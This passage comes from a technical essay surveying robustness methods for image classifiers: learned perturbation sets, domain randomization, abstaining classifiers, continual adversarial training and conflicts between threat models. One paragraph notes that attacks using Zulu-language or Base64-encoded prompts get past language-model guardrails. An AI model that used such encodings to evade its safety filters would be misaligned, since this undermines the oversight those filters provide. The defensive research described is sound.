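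One group of tests asks whether training on a mild version of a condition prepares a classifier for a severe one. The tests use pictures of traffic signs with effects graded from level 0 (none) to level 5. G learned from unlabeled pictures at levels 0 and 2, and one classifier trained on labeled pictures at level 0 plus the outputs of G. A second classifier trained in the ordinary way on labeled pictures at both levels. In level-3 snow the two scored almost the same, at 88.0% and 86.5%. At level 5, the classifier trained with G scored 70.7% in snow and 70.1% in haze, compared with 60.9% and 47.5% for the other. The results don't show whether the set produced by G already contained something like level-5 snow or whether the classifier extrapolated beyond it.

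Real conditions also occur in combinations, which a list of separate families misses. Composing models covers some of these combinations. Robey and colleagues take a model for brightness and another for contrast, and feed the output of one into the other. This lets them train a classifier for pictures with both changes without having any such pictures. On ImageNet pictures with both changes, accuracy rose from 13.6% to 49.9%. For brightness with snow, the gain was only five points, from 53.3% to 58.3%, and for contrast with fog, accuracy rose from 8.4% to a still poor 23.2%.

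The most interesting tests apply a variation model to data it was not trained on. A model that had learned to turn blue backgrounds red on handwritten digits raised accuracy on recolored Japanese characters from 47.9% to 89.1%. A model of brightness from German traffic signs raised accuracy on dark images from a different collection of signs from 47.6% to 73.0%. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) reports some reuses that achieved little. When the same brightness model was applied to overexposed signs, accuracy started at 66.0% and reached at most 66.6% with the two algorithms that draw δ at random, but 72.8% with gradient search. A decolorization model raised accuracy on house numbers from 76.1% to 77.1%.

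The thesis also describes a case where a learned set removed a shortcut. In the training data, every zero had a red background and every other digit had a blue one. On test digits with red backgrounds, a classifier trained the ordinary way scored 9.8%. That is the share of zeros in the MNIST test set, so the classifier had evidently labeled every red digit a zero. With a learned model of background color, the score was 97.5%. That model learned from the same pictures how to vary the background, without a hand-written rule.

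The same sign picture appears at every level of the graded snow, so the snow was added to it, and the ImageNet weather is also artificial. Better evidence about natural variation comes from unedited photographs of house numbers that Robey and colleagues sorted by measured brightness. With labeled dark photographs and unlabeled bright ones, they raised accuracy on bright photographs from 30.5% to 70.9%. That is a large gain on real pictures, though brightness is a fairly simple factor.

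The worst-case search contributed less than the method's framing suggests. Robey finds that algorithms based on random draws beat gradient search for almost all the kinds of variation he tried. In one test on house numbers by Robey and colleagues, accuracy fell from 81.9% with one step of gradient search to 76.3% with fifty. These tests measure average-case accuracy on ordinary test pictures, so the result isn't paradoxical, but it does mean that the gains come mostly from varied training data. The coverage inequality, which is about a maximum, explains little of them.

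### What the examples leave out

A learned set covers only the kinds of variation found in its training data. A generator trained on clear and snowy streets can't be expected to produce a flooded one. Even for snow, Robey and colleagues concede that the learned model isn't guaranteed to be faithful. They saved copies of a contrast model during its training and used each to train a classifier. The copy from step 10 produced random noise and was about as useful as no model. Later copies, up to step 4,000, made the classifiers steadily more robust.

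The reply is that a developer can extend a learned set by adding data, without naming the factors that vary in it. For example, a developer writing a better snow filter has to remember that drivers turn on their headlights in snow, whereas photographs of snowy streets already show the headlights on. A camera fixed above a junction for a year would record many changes that nobody had thought to include.

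A learned set seems to be a real advance over the handwritten list, because its boundary depends on the data someone has collected rather than what they could imagine. If new pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, the error on a held-out sample estimates how well the set reproduces changes from that source. A developer could run the same check on a fog filter, but would have to work out a new formula to fix a miss. Misses are easier to fix with a learned set, because the developer can add the missed pairs to the next round of training.

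Collecting photographs also has limits. The method of Robey and colleagues requires someone to sort photographs into two piles, with and without snow, so that person must already recognize snow as a condition worth separating. G may also learn other differences between the piles. If the snowy photographs come mostly from villages, for example, G may learn to add village houses along with the snow. Pairs from a fixed camera avoid that problem but show only what happened in front of the camera. An event that occurs once in ten years is probably missing from a year of photographs, and a held-out sample from the same year will not reveal the gap.

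### Reality as one more variation

Robotics researchers can change a simulated scene before the image is rendered. If they move a lamp, the shadows and reflections change with it. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) proposed varying simulated scenes as widely as possible. With enough variability in the simulator, they wrote, the real world may appear to the model as "just another variation". A robot could then learn entirely in simulation, where practice is inexpensive and doesn't damage equipment.

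They tested the idea on a modest task, finding the position of a simple geometric object on a table from a single camera picture. For every training picture the simulator drew new values for

- the number, position and shine of the lights,
- the position, angle and field of view of the camera,
- the number and shape of distracting objects on the table, and
- the texture of every surface, which was a random flat color, a gradient or a checker pattern.

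The detector learned without any real photographs of the task. On 480 webcam pictures taken in uncontrolled lighting, it located objects to within about 1.5 cm on average, which was accurate enough for a robot to grasp objects in a cluttered scene.

The detector probably worked on the webcam pictures because color and texture changed so often in training that only shape and size remained useful for recognizing an object, and shape and size are just as useful in reality. It is less likely that the simulated set covered the webcam pictures, as "just another variation" literally implies, because the renderer was not meant to be photorealistic and the random checkerboards looked nothing like the laboratory. The real pictures also showed cables on the floor, which the simulator never included, and the detector still worked. Varying the listed factors wildly therefore helped it handle a factor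 that was not listed.

The transfer was incomplete. The error was three to five times larger in reality than in simulation, where it was 0.3 to 0.5 cm, and Tobin and colleagues say the detector still overfit the simulated data. For a partly hidden tetrahedron, the average error was 3.2 cm with a spread of 5.8 cm, so some individual errors were probably very large.

Nothing in the training objective specifically targets such errors. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization*, a 2021 robotics paper, writes the objective out. Let r stand for the properties that matter, such as the object's position, e for those that don't, such as its texture, and o(r, e) for the rendered picture. Domain randomization minimizes

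$$\mathbb{E}_{e}\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\mid r,e}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(o(r,e)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

If the correct answer y does not depend on e, minimizing this average tends to make the model insensitive to e. But because it is an average rather than a maximum, it can be low even when the model fails badly on a few combinations of light and texture.

The method also depends on someone choosing a list of parameters and their ranges. *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (2020) describes it as training over a set of N randomization parameters, which makes it a parametric family whose parameters describe the scene instead of the picture. This helps because one lamp can produce many effects that nobody has to describe separately.

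Later work in robotics has relied less on variety alone than the original slogan suggests. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) describes the usual practice, citing OpenAI's work on a robot hand that manipulates objects as an example. Engineers first build a simulator close to the real environment and calibrate it against the physical system. They then randomize around it so that the random versions can cover the variability of the real world. Policies (programs that choose a robot's actions) trained this way have worked on physical robots without further training. Even Tobin and colleagues, who avoided precise calibration, placed the simulated camera by hand near the real one's position and varied it within a box of 10 × 5 × 10 cm.

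Other researchers use real trials to set the ranges. *Robust Reinforcement Learning-based Autonomous Driving Agent for Simulation and Real World* (2020) describes a method that repeatedly compares a policy's behavior in simulation and in reality, then shifts the distribution of simulator parameters to bring the two closer. Another method, automatic domain randomization, makes the simulated environments progressively harder. Fitting the ranges to real trials makes domain randomization similar to a learned perturbation set, except that it uses a physics engine instead of a neural generator.

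A physics engine has an advantage over a neural generator because its outputs follow the laws programmed into it, even far from the data. But its set of parameters is fixed. Tobin and colleagues list bending parts, slack in gears, wear and fluid flow as effects that simulators of the time did not capture, and refitting a simulator that has no parameter for wear will not add one. Sometimes another parameter can stand in for the missing one. Tobin and colleagues cite a robot that learned to pivot a tool in its gripper under randomized friction and delays, and then succeeded on real hardware even when the estimates of its physical parameters were wrong.

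## The case for doing without a fixed perturbation set

Before the model is deployed, someone must decide which changes a fog filter, learned generator or simulator can produce. Some researchers think it is a mistake to fix this set in advance. They have proposed letting the classifier abstain, having it learn the set from an attacker, and updating the classifier whenever a new kind of change appears.

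### Declining to answer

In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) put no limit on the inputs a classifier may encounter. Labeled training examples come from a distribution P, and test inputs come from another distribution Q, which can be anything. They assume that the same rule f gives the correct label under both distributions, and that f belongs to a known class of classifiers with a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension measures how flexible a class is by the size of the largest set of inputs that its members can label in every possible way. The classifier may refuse to label some inputs, and the learner sees a sample of unlabeled inputs from Q before deciding which to refuse.

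An example with numbers on a line shows why the learner needs both the option to refuse and the unlabeled sample. The correct answer is yes between two unknown points and no everywhere else. Suppose every training example is a no. The interval must then lie in a gap between training points, but the data don't show which one. If thousands of new inputs fall into one gap, they may all be yes or all be no, so a classifier that can't refuse may get every one of them wrong. But if it refused every gap, it would refuse almost everything, including future inputs from P. The unlabeled sample shows which gaps contain many new inputs. The classifier refuses any gap that holds more than k of them and answers no elsewhere. Since the interval fits inside a single gap, the classifier makes at most k errors on the sample.

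The general method first trains a classifier h on the labeled data. It then searches the class for a second classifier that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on a sizable share of the unlabeled inputs, and it refuses to classify all inputs on which the two disagree. It repeats the search until no such classifier is left. The search could find the correct rule f, because f also fits all the training data. If h were still wrong on a sizable share of the inputs it accepts, f would disagree with it there, and the search would not have stopped.

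Let R be the set of refused inputs, d the VC dimension, and n the number of labeled examples and also of unlabeled ones. With probability at least 1 − γ,

$$\Pr_{x\sim Q}\big[x\notin R,\;h(x)\ne f(x)\big]\le 2\alpha,\qquad \Pr_{x\sim P}\big[x\in R\big]\le\alpha,\qquad \alpha=\sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}}+\frac{8\ln(16/\gamma)}{n}$$

Intervals have a VC dimension of 2. With 100,000 examples of each kind and 99% confidence, α is about 4.5%, so the classifier gives wrong answers on at most 9% of inputs from Q and refuses at most 4.5% of inputs from P. Halving these figures takes about four times as much data, compared with about twice as much in ordinary learning, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no method can improve on this rate. The formula is of little use for neural networks. With 50,000 examples, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, α exceeds 100% once the VC dimension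 d passes about 540, and d is far larger for a modern image classifier.

The second inequality limits refusals on P, the training distribution. For the new inputs, the guarantee is only

$$\Pr_{x\sim Q}[x\in R]\;\le\;\Pr_{x\sim P}[x\in R]+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Photographs of sunny streets and of snowy streets hardly overlap, so a classifier trained on the first may refuse every one of the second without violating the guarantee.

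Goldwasser and colleagues trained a handwriting classifier on eight lowercase letters, then tested it on a mixture of those letters and their capitals. A simple version of their method accurately labeled the letters it accepted, but most of those it refused to label were capitals. A capital A is a natural variant with the same correct label as a lowercase one, so a robust classifier would have labeled it.

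In a second experiment, an attacker found one misclassified example of each letter and repeated it 3,000 times, changing a single pixel by at most 4 steps out of 256. An earlier method failed on these copies because it chooses what to refuse without looking at test inputs. The simple version of the new method could keep both errors and refusals low, because the copies stood out as a group. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that lung scans of COVID patients could have formed such a cluster for a classifier trained before 2019, with no attacker involved. But the cluster is visible only after enough scans arrive, so a system that answers immediately has to label the first ones without it.

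The method also needs a procedure that finds the best classifier in the class for any labeled sample, which can be computationally hard. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives the first efficient complete algorithms for some basic classes, such as classifiers with a single flat boundary. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a guarantee that weakens as the classifier refuses fewer inputs. If the classifier refuses at most a share η of training inputs, its error on the accepted test inputs is at most (λ + training error)/η, where λ reflects how well a single classifier can fit both distributions. When the numerator is 1% and η is 5%, the bound is 20%.

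Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, take a more practical route to refusal and need no sample of test inputs. Ordinary adversarial training demands a confident, correct answer everywhere inside the norm ball. They instead teach the network to become less confident as a picture moves away from the original. For a picture x + δ and K classes, the training target gives the correct label a weight of λ(δ) and spreads the rest evenly over all classes:

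$$\lambda(\delta)=\Big(1-\min\big(1,\|\delta\|_\infty/\varepsilon\big)\Big)^{10}$$

A tenth of the way to the edge of the ball, λ is about 0.35, and halfway it is 0.001. The hope is that the network will also lack confidence on changes past the edge, which it never encountered in training. In use, it refuses any picture for which its highest confidence is below a threshold. Stutz and colleagues set this threshold so that the network refuses at most 1% of the unaltered pictures it would have labeled correctly.

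The table compares this method with ordinary adversarial training, using the same threshold rule for both. Each figure is the percentage of errors among accepted pictures when an attacker looks for confident mistakes. Both methods used only the attack in the first row for training.

| Attack | House numbers, ordinary | House numbers, calibrated | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
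| L-infinity, training radius | 56.0 | 39.1 | 62.7 | 68.4 |
| L-infinity, double radius | 88.4 | 53.1 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| L2 | 99.4 | 29.0 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
| A few pixels, changed freely | 73.6 | 3.5 | 74.4 | 23.0 |
| Border of the picture | 33.6 | 3.7 | 78.7 | 66.1 |

The improvement on unseen attacks is large for house numbers but uneven for CIFAR-10, where doubling the radius of the familiar attack defeats both methods. A network isn't guaranteed to extrapolate low confidence, and in these tests it sometimes didn't. The calibrated network also had a lower error on CIFAR-10 pictures with common corruptions such as blur (8.5% versus 16.2%). But that figure, too, counts only the pictures the network labeled, and the 1% limit on refusals applies only to unaltered pictures.

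### Learning the set from an attacker

In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) want a classifier that makes a prediction for every input. They assume that each input x has a perturbation set S(x), but the learner doesn't know what it contains and finds out by having its classifiers attacked.

The most helpful attacker is a perfect attack oracle. The learner submits a classifier and a labeled picture, and the oracle either confirms that the classifier is right on all of S(x) or returns a member of S(x) that the classifier gets wrong. A simple algorithm goes through the training pictures, learns from each failure and stops after a full pass with no failures. With enough training pictures, the final classifier has a low worst-case risk on S(x), even though the learner never receives a description of S(x).

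Real attack programs such as projected gradient descent can miss a classifier's errors. With such an imperfect attacker, the guarantee covers only future attacks by the same attacker, provided that attacker doesn't change over time. Montasser and colleagues also consider an attacker who targets a classifier already in use. After each successful attack, the learner sees the altered input and its correct label, and updates the classifier. In this setting, the guarantee limits the total number of successful attacks, however long the attacks continue.

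That limit is the Littlestone dimension of the class of classifiers, which is the number of mistakes the best possible learner makes in the worst case, when an opponent chooses the examples one at a time and reveals the correct answer after each. The opponent's answers must all fit some member of the class. This dimension can be much larger than the VC dimension. For example, a class might contain rules that answer yes up to a cutoff and no beyond it, with 1,024 possible cutoffs. No rule can answer no at a lower point and yes at a higher one, so the VC dimension is 1. But an opponent can keep asking about the middle of the remaining range and declare the learner's answer wrong each time. Each question halves the number of possible cutoffs, so the opponent can force log₂ 1,024 = 10 mistakes. If the cutoff can be any real number, the opponent never runs out of questions, and the Littlestone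 dimension is infinite.

This difference determines how much harder robust learning becomes when S(x) is unknown. When the learner knows the set, a finite VC dimension is enough. With only a perfect oracle, Montasser and colleagues prove that robust learning is possible for every S(x) exactly when the Littlestone dimension is finite. Real-valued cutoffs are therefore learnable with a known set but not with an unknown one. The number of training pictures one of their algorithms needs doesn't depend on the Littlestone dimension, but its number of queries can grow exponentially with quantities related to the VC dimension. For cutoffs, the necessary number of queries grows with the Littlestone dimension even if the learner knows the distribution of unaltered pictures exactly.

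Someone also has to supply the oracle. Montasser and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who programs a perfect one still has to specify S(x) inside it, so the fixed set is now in the oracle instead of the training algorithm. For natural variation, the only complete oracle is the world, and a developer can't query it for a version of a street that the classifier gets wrong or for confirmation that no such version exists.

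One could instead treat the weather as an imperfect attacker whose changes to pictures don't depend on the classifier. The changed pictures would then form another fixed distribution, and making a classifier robust to them would be ordinary learning from a sample. Rare events missing from the sample would remain a problem, as they were for generators trained on photographs.

The live model fits natural variation better. A fleet of cars could report its errors and receive updates, and the limit on the number of errors would hold without anyone describing the changes in advance. But somebody has to notice each error and supply the correct label. The guarantee also requires that some classifier in the class labels every changed input correctly. It limits the number of failures but not the harm each one does.

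### Updating after deployment

Dai and colleagues make failure and recovery part of the goal. On a broad benchmark, they note, the best defense had an accuracy of only 3.3% under the worst attack. The updates they recommend are meant to provide adversarial resilience, the ability to recover quickly from a new attack. Suppose the attacker's list of attack types grows from K to K′ at time t. Let M_t be the model in use at that time and E(M, K) its error on the attacks in K. A resilient defense satisfies

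$$E(M_t,K)\le\delta_{\text{known}},\qquad E(M_t,K')\le\delta_{\text{new}},\qquad E(M_{t+\Delta t},K')\le\delta_{\text{known}}$$

where δ_known is no larger than δ_new. The model has to handle old attacks well at all times. It may do worse on the new one, within a stated limit, for a recovery time Δt. Its error on unaltered inputs must also stay below a separate limit throughout.

A defender who learns about attacks only from the inputs that arrive in use has neither the correct labels nor the unaltered originals. An attacker can also send misleading inputs so that the updates damage the model. Dai and colleagues therefore propose a simpler problem, continual adaptive robustness, in which the defender learns the definition of each new attack, for example from a published paper. The defender can then generate examples of the attack from its own labeled training data. This solves the problem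 of missing labels, but the defender again relies on a written list of perturbation sets, which now grows after deployment. For natural variation, someone would still have to write each definition or learn it from examples.

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, built the first defense specifically for this problem. They train a classifier against one attack and briefly retrain it whenever another appears, penalizing throughout how far an attack can move the classifier's raw output scores. They prove that the gap between the losses under two attacks is limited by how far each attack can move those scores, so keeping the movement small should help against both old and new attacks.

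In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, the defender first knew only the L2 attack and then learned of three others in turn. The table shows accuracy after each stage for a version that uses all known attacks during retraining. "All four" is union accuracy.

| Newest known attack | L2 | Spatial | L-infinity | Recoloring | All four | Hours of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 69.8 | 48.2 | 34.0 | 65.5 | 31.3 | 17.2 |
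| Spatial | 59.2 | 65.1 | 15.4 | 63.3 | 15.3 | 3.5 |
| L-infinity | 68.0 | 61.6 | 36.6 | 72.2 | 35.5 | 2.9 |
| Recoloring | 68.1 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 72.4 | 34.9 | 3.4 |

Each update took about three hours. Training from scratch against the worst of the four attacks took 61 hours and reached a union accuracy of 37.4%, only slightly better than the updated model's. The penalty and the continued use of old attacks made a large difference. When the defender retrained on the newest attack alone, without the penalty, accuracy on the spatial attack fell from 54.5% to 11.2% after one more update and to 3.9% after two.

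The three updates raised union accuracy only from 31.3% to 34.9%. Most of the robustness to all four attacks came from the penalty in the first stage, before the defender knew of the other three. Without that penalty, the first model had a union accuracy of 1.2%. An update can also leave a model more vulnerable to the next attack. The update against the spatial attack more than halved accuracy on the L-infinity attack, which arrived next. On two other datasets, training from scratch gave better results than updating.

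In *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training*, Wang, Wang and Qian (2025) reduce forgetting by giving each attack type its own small router, which selects from a shared pool of trainable modules. After a sequence of seven attacks on ImageNet, their model was 60.7% to 64.1% accurate on each, compared with 54.8% to 57.7% for the best earlier method they tested. However, most of the seven are different ways of searching for small pixel changes, and the defender has to know the type of each attack during training.

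Developers have also applied continual updating to guardrails, the filters that screen what users send to a language model. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guardrail that learns from prompts it flags as unusual. It took between 2 and 38 update steps, with a median of 2, to reach its best performance on a new attack. That best performance was lower for some attacks, such as prompts in Zulu or in an encoding called Base64. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) presents a self-updating guardrail for use in production. The paper notes that harmful content may never trigger an update if it looks like ordinary traffic, and that a guardrail with a memory of past attacks can't store an attack before encountering it.

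The first failures come before the update, and their number depends on how long it takes to notice them. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, lists delayed feedback about successful attacks among the main obstacles to adaptive defenses and recommends measuring cumulative harm. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues' definition would leave out part of that harm, because its recovery period begins when the defender discovers the attack. Suppose a service labels a million pictures a day, one in a hundred shows a new condition, and the classifier gets half of those wrong. If noticing and fixing the problem takes three days, the service makes 15,000 errors. That may be tolerable for sorting holiday photographs, but a single misread stop sign can kill someone, however quickly the classifier is fixed afterward.

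Each of these proposals avoids the need to claim that S(x) covers deployment, but introduces refusals, queries or early failures. Whether those are acceptable depends on the use. A hospital can pass a refused scan to a radiologist. A social network can tolerate a new way around its filter for a few days if it then fixes the filter. A car that enters sudden fog at full speed can't safely refuse to interpret what is ahead or wait for an update, so its developers still have to prepare it for fog.

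## Can a set be wide enough and still preserve the right answer?

To train a classifier to handle fog, we have to decide how thick the fog in S(x) can get. If S(x) includes only thin fog, it will miss some real fog. If it includes fog thick enough to turn every picture the same gray, the classifier will be trained to label one gray picture "stop sign" and an identical one "speed limit." A useful set has to cover natural variation, preserve the correct label, and leave a training problem that a network can solve.

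Norm balls have the same problem. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an L-infinity radius of 0.5 is enough to turn any picture into uniform gray. That gray picture then belongs to S(x) for every x, so no classifier can have better worst-case accuracy than one that always gives the most common label. The problem begins at radii well below 0.5.

### Equal distances, different objects

The rose hip pictures of Muthukumar and colleagues include one more change, as large in L-infinity distance as the noise and the blur, that turns the picture into one of another class. A classifier that is robust on an L-infinity ball large enough to include the noisy rose hip must also label this picture a rose hip, which is wrong. A smaller ball avoids this error but excludes the noisy picture.

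L2 distance has the same defect. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) changed a photograph of a tennis ball in two ways. A nearly invisible change had an L2 length of 24.3, while replacing the ball with a strawberry had an L2 length of only 23.2.

These distances are large, but the customary radii may still include pictures whose right answer has changed. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, checked the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255 by showing people attacked pictures that had fooled their best model. They estimate that about 10% of attacked pictures no longer fit their original label, so people would score only about 90% on this test. The human study was small, and attacks on a highly robust model tend to produce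 pictures that also confuse people. Still, the result suggests that the standard ball is too wide, because it contains pictures that no longer look like their class, and also too narrow, because it leaves out a photograph brightened by 4% of the pixel range.

### Direction as well as distance

Muthukumar and colleagues propose to measure where a change leads as well as how large it is. They call a direction unsafe if moving far enough along it changes the correct label. Their threat function, projected displacement, gives every change δ to a picture x a score:

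$$d(x,\delta)=\max_{u\in U(x)}\frac{\max(\langle\delta,u\rangle,\,0)}{g(x,u)}$$

U(x) is the set of unsafe directions, each with length 1. The inner product ⟨δ, u⟩ measures how far δ moves the picture along u, and g(x, u) is the distance along u at which the label changes. A score of 1 means that δ moves the picture the full distance g(x, u) along some unsafe direction u.

Nobody knows exactly where labels change, so the threat model uses an approximation. For ImageNet, it is based on 50 training pictures from each class. Each of the 49,950 pictures from the 999 classes other than that of x defines one unsafe direction, which points from x toward that picture, and the label is assumed to change halfway there. Suppose one such picture lies 10 units east of x, which puts the halfway point at 5 units. A change of 6 units due east scores 6/5 = 1.2. A change of 3 units east and 8 north is longer,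 about 8.5 units, but scores only 3/5 = 0.6 because only the eastward part counts. Random noise scores low because it hardly points toward any of the pictures.

With the halfway rule, a change scores at most 1 exactly when the altered picture is at least as close to x, in L2 distance, as to any of the 49,950 others. The permitted set therefore contains the pictures a nearest-neighbor classifier would assign to x, including those it assigns wrongly. The strawberry swap, for example, has length 23.2, so it can score above 1 only if one of the chosen pictures lies within 46.4 of the original, which is unlikely for unrelated photographs. The threat function would probably rate the swap as safe.

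The experiments did not test such cases. Muthukumar and colleagues applied 30 kinds of corruption at five severities to 5,000 ImageNet pictures and compared the average scores with those of unsafe changes. Each unsafe change was the difference between two whole photographs of different classes, a much larger change than swapping one object. L-infinity distance could not separate the two groups, since many harmless corruptions scored as high as the unsafe changes. Projected displacement separated most of them, about as well as DreamSim, a neural distance measure that other researchers tuned on human judgments. But both measures gave high scores to the most severe weather and digital corruptions, so a cutoff that excludes unsafe changes also excludes heavy snow and fog.

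They also retested models from the RobustBench leaderboard, allowing only changes within an L-infinity radius of 16/255 that had a low enough score. The best model's accuracy rose from 25% to 32%, and another's rose from 4% to 17%. Some increase was to be expected, because removing pictures from a perturbation set can never lower worst-case accuracy. They ran a standard attack and then moved its results into the permitted set, so an attack designed for that set might find more errors. They leave the design of a training method to others.

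If the exact unsafe directions and label boundaries were known, the threat function would never give a label-changing picture a score below 1. But knowing them for every picture would amount to solving the classification task. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) prove a general version of this in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They call a distance aligned if every picture is closer to all pictures of its own class than to any picture of another class. With such a distance, one labeled example per class would be enough to classify every picture correctly, by giving it the label of the nearest example. Constructing the distance is therefore as hard as the original task.

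This result rules out an easy general-purpose distance, but a threat model doesn't need one. It only has to include the variants of x that matter and exclude pictures with another label. A fog simulator can do this without measuring distance between classes. Fog doesn't alter the sign, so the label stays the same until the fog hides the sign. The designer needs to know how fog works and how much fog would hide the sign, but not how to tell every sign from every other. A wide set that preserves the label is therefore much easier to build around a known cause than around a distance, although it then covers only that cause.

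### Answers that fail to change

A set that is too wide creates an impossible target and can also teach the classifier to ignore differences that change the right answer. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) distinguish semantic changes, which alter the correct label, from nuisance changes, which don't. A classifier is excessively invariant if it gives the same answer after a semantic change.

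Ordinary networks already have this flaw. Jacobsen and colleagues built an image classifier that can also run backward, from its internal values to a picture. Only some of those values affect the label. They combined those values from one ImageNet picture with the remaining values from another, then ran the network backward. The resulting picture looked like the second one, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first for all 1,000 classes. The researchers think the usual loss function is a major cause, because it doesn't reward a network for using more evidence than it needs to predict the training labels.

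Adversarial training on a wide set can make this worse. Tramèr and colleagues tested this on the handwritten digits of MNIST, the only image task on which researchers had achieved robustness to large changes. Their program altered a digit to look more like a similar digit of another class, staying within a fixed L-infinity radius. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labeled the results, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% agreed on a new label.

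At a radius of 0.4, the program succeeded on 37% of digits and the hand-made alterations on 88%. Tramèr and colleagues then tested a model proven to be at least 87% accurate under any change of up to 0.4. On the program's 100 pictures, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the people only 63% of the time. On the hand-made pictures, it agreed with them 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it counted the original label as the right answer even when people saw a different digit in the altered picture.

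The robust models also did worse than an undefended one. On successful alterations of up to 0.3, an undefended network agreed with the human labels in 33% of cases, while a network trained to withstand changes of that size agreed in none. Agreement fell as the training radius grew, and even radii below 0.1 lowered it somewhat. The samples were small, and MNIST digits are unusually easy to alter in this way. But the pattern is what one would expect if the networks learned to give the same answer across a region that contains other digits.

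Training on wrong labels didn't ruin accuracy on ordinary digits because MNIST digits are clean and centered. The ambiguous pictures between classes never appear in the test set, and a network can use clues that work only on such data. The number of bright pixels, for example, is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST and survives changes of 0.4, although it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. When Tramèr and colleagues also rotated and shifted the digits during training, which preserves their labels, the networks' labels matched people's more often. The networks trained at large radii still did worse than an undefended one.

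### When two families conflict

Even if each family of changes preserves the label, there may be no good classifier for their union. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, call two families mutually exclusive if no classifier has a lower average error across the two than a trivial one that ignores the input.

They prove that such pairs exist in a simple statistical setting. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, x₀, equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise. There are also d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean yη and variance 1, where η = α/√d for a constant α. Each weak feature alone is a poor predictor of y, but their sum can be a good one. For example, if d = 10,000 and α = 2, then η is 0.02. The sum has a mean of 200 for positive examples and a standard deviation of 100,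 so its sign matches y 97.7% of the time.

One attacker may change every feature by up to 2η, an L-infinity limit. The other may make changes whose sizes add up to at most 2, an L1 limit. In the numerical example, the first attacker can move each feature by 0.04, which is far too little to flip x₀ but enough to shift the sum of the weak features by 400 and reverse its sign. The second attacker can flip x₀ but shift the sum by only 2. A classifier that uses x₀ withstands the first attack, and one that uses the sum withstands the second.

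No classifier can do well against both, and a short argument shows why. Let the L1 attacker flip the strong feature of a positive example. Let the L-infinity attacker raise all the weak features of a negative example by 2η. The two altered examples now have exactly the same distribution: the strong feature is usually −1 and the weak features have mean +η. Whatever a classifier answers, its error rates on these two groups add up to at least 1. The same holds with the classes swapped, so the average error over the two attacks is at least

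$$\tfrac12\big(R_{\infty}+R_{1}\big)\;\ge\;\tfrac12$$

where R∞ and R₁ are the error rates under each attack. The sign classifier with three features fails for a similar reason. Either attack alone leaves enough evidence to tell the classes apart, but allowing both makes them overlap.

Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for L-infinity noise combined with small rotations and shifts. The rotations and shifts can move the strong feature to one of N positions and hide it among the weak ones. The average error is then at least 1/2 minus a term that shrinks as 1/√N.

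In experiments, they trained networks on whichever of two attacks did more damage to each picture. The table compares these networks with networks trained on only one of the attacks. The "no conflict" column takes the accuracy of each single-attack network on the attack it was trained on and gives the lower of the two. This is the highest union accuracy one could expect if gaining robustness to one attack did not reduce robustness to the other. In the last column, the attacker may combine a weaker version of each attack.

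| Data and attacks | Best specialist, either attack | Trained on both, either attack | No conflict | Trained on both, combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L-infinity and rotation | 0.2 | 83.8 | 91.4 | 62.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity and L1 | 53.1 | 61.1 | 66.2 | 58.0 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity and rotation | 8.7 | 65.7 | 71.0 | 56.0 |

Models trained on both attacks scored five to eight points below the ideal but far better than models trained on one. Combined attacks are a more serious problem for coverage, especially with rotation, because a union of families doesn't include them.

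Accuracy was lowest, at about 50%, on MNIST with L-infinity, L1 and L2 attacks together. This was partly due to a training failure called gradient masking. The network learned to ignore small pixel values, which left the L1 and L2 attacks used in training with no gradient to follow. It appeared robust to those attacks, but attacks that don't use gradients fooled it.

Later methods have improved on these results. The method in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) chooses among the norms at each step of the attack, instead of running a separate attack for each. It reached 47.0% union accuracy on CIFAR-10 under L-infinity, L2 and L1 attacks, compared with 40.6% for earlier methods. In *Robust CurveMoE*, Zhang and Wang (2026) build a network with several specialized parts and a router that chooses among them for each image. Its union accuracy was 2.37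 points higher on CIFAR-100 and 2.13 points higher on ImageNet-100 than that of the best earlier method they tested. A model that does well against one norm can still be weak against another. In the *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) comparison, a model trained on the union of three norms ranks near the top under L1 attacks but only 15th under L-infinity attacks.

### Do natural factors conflict in the same way?

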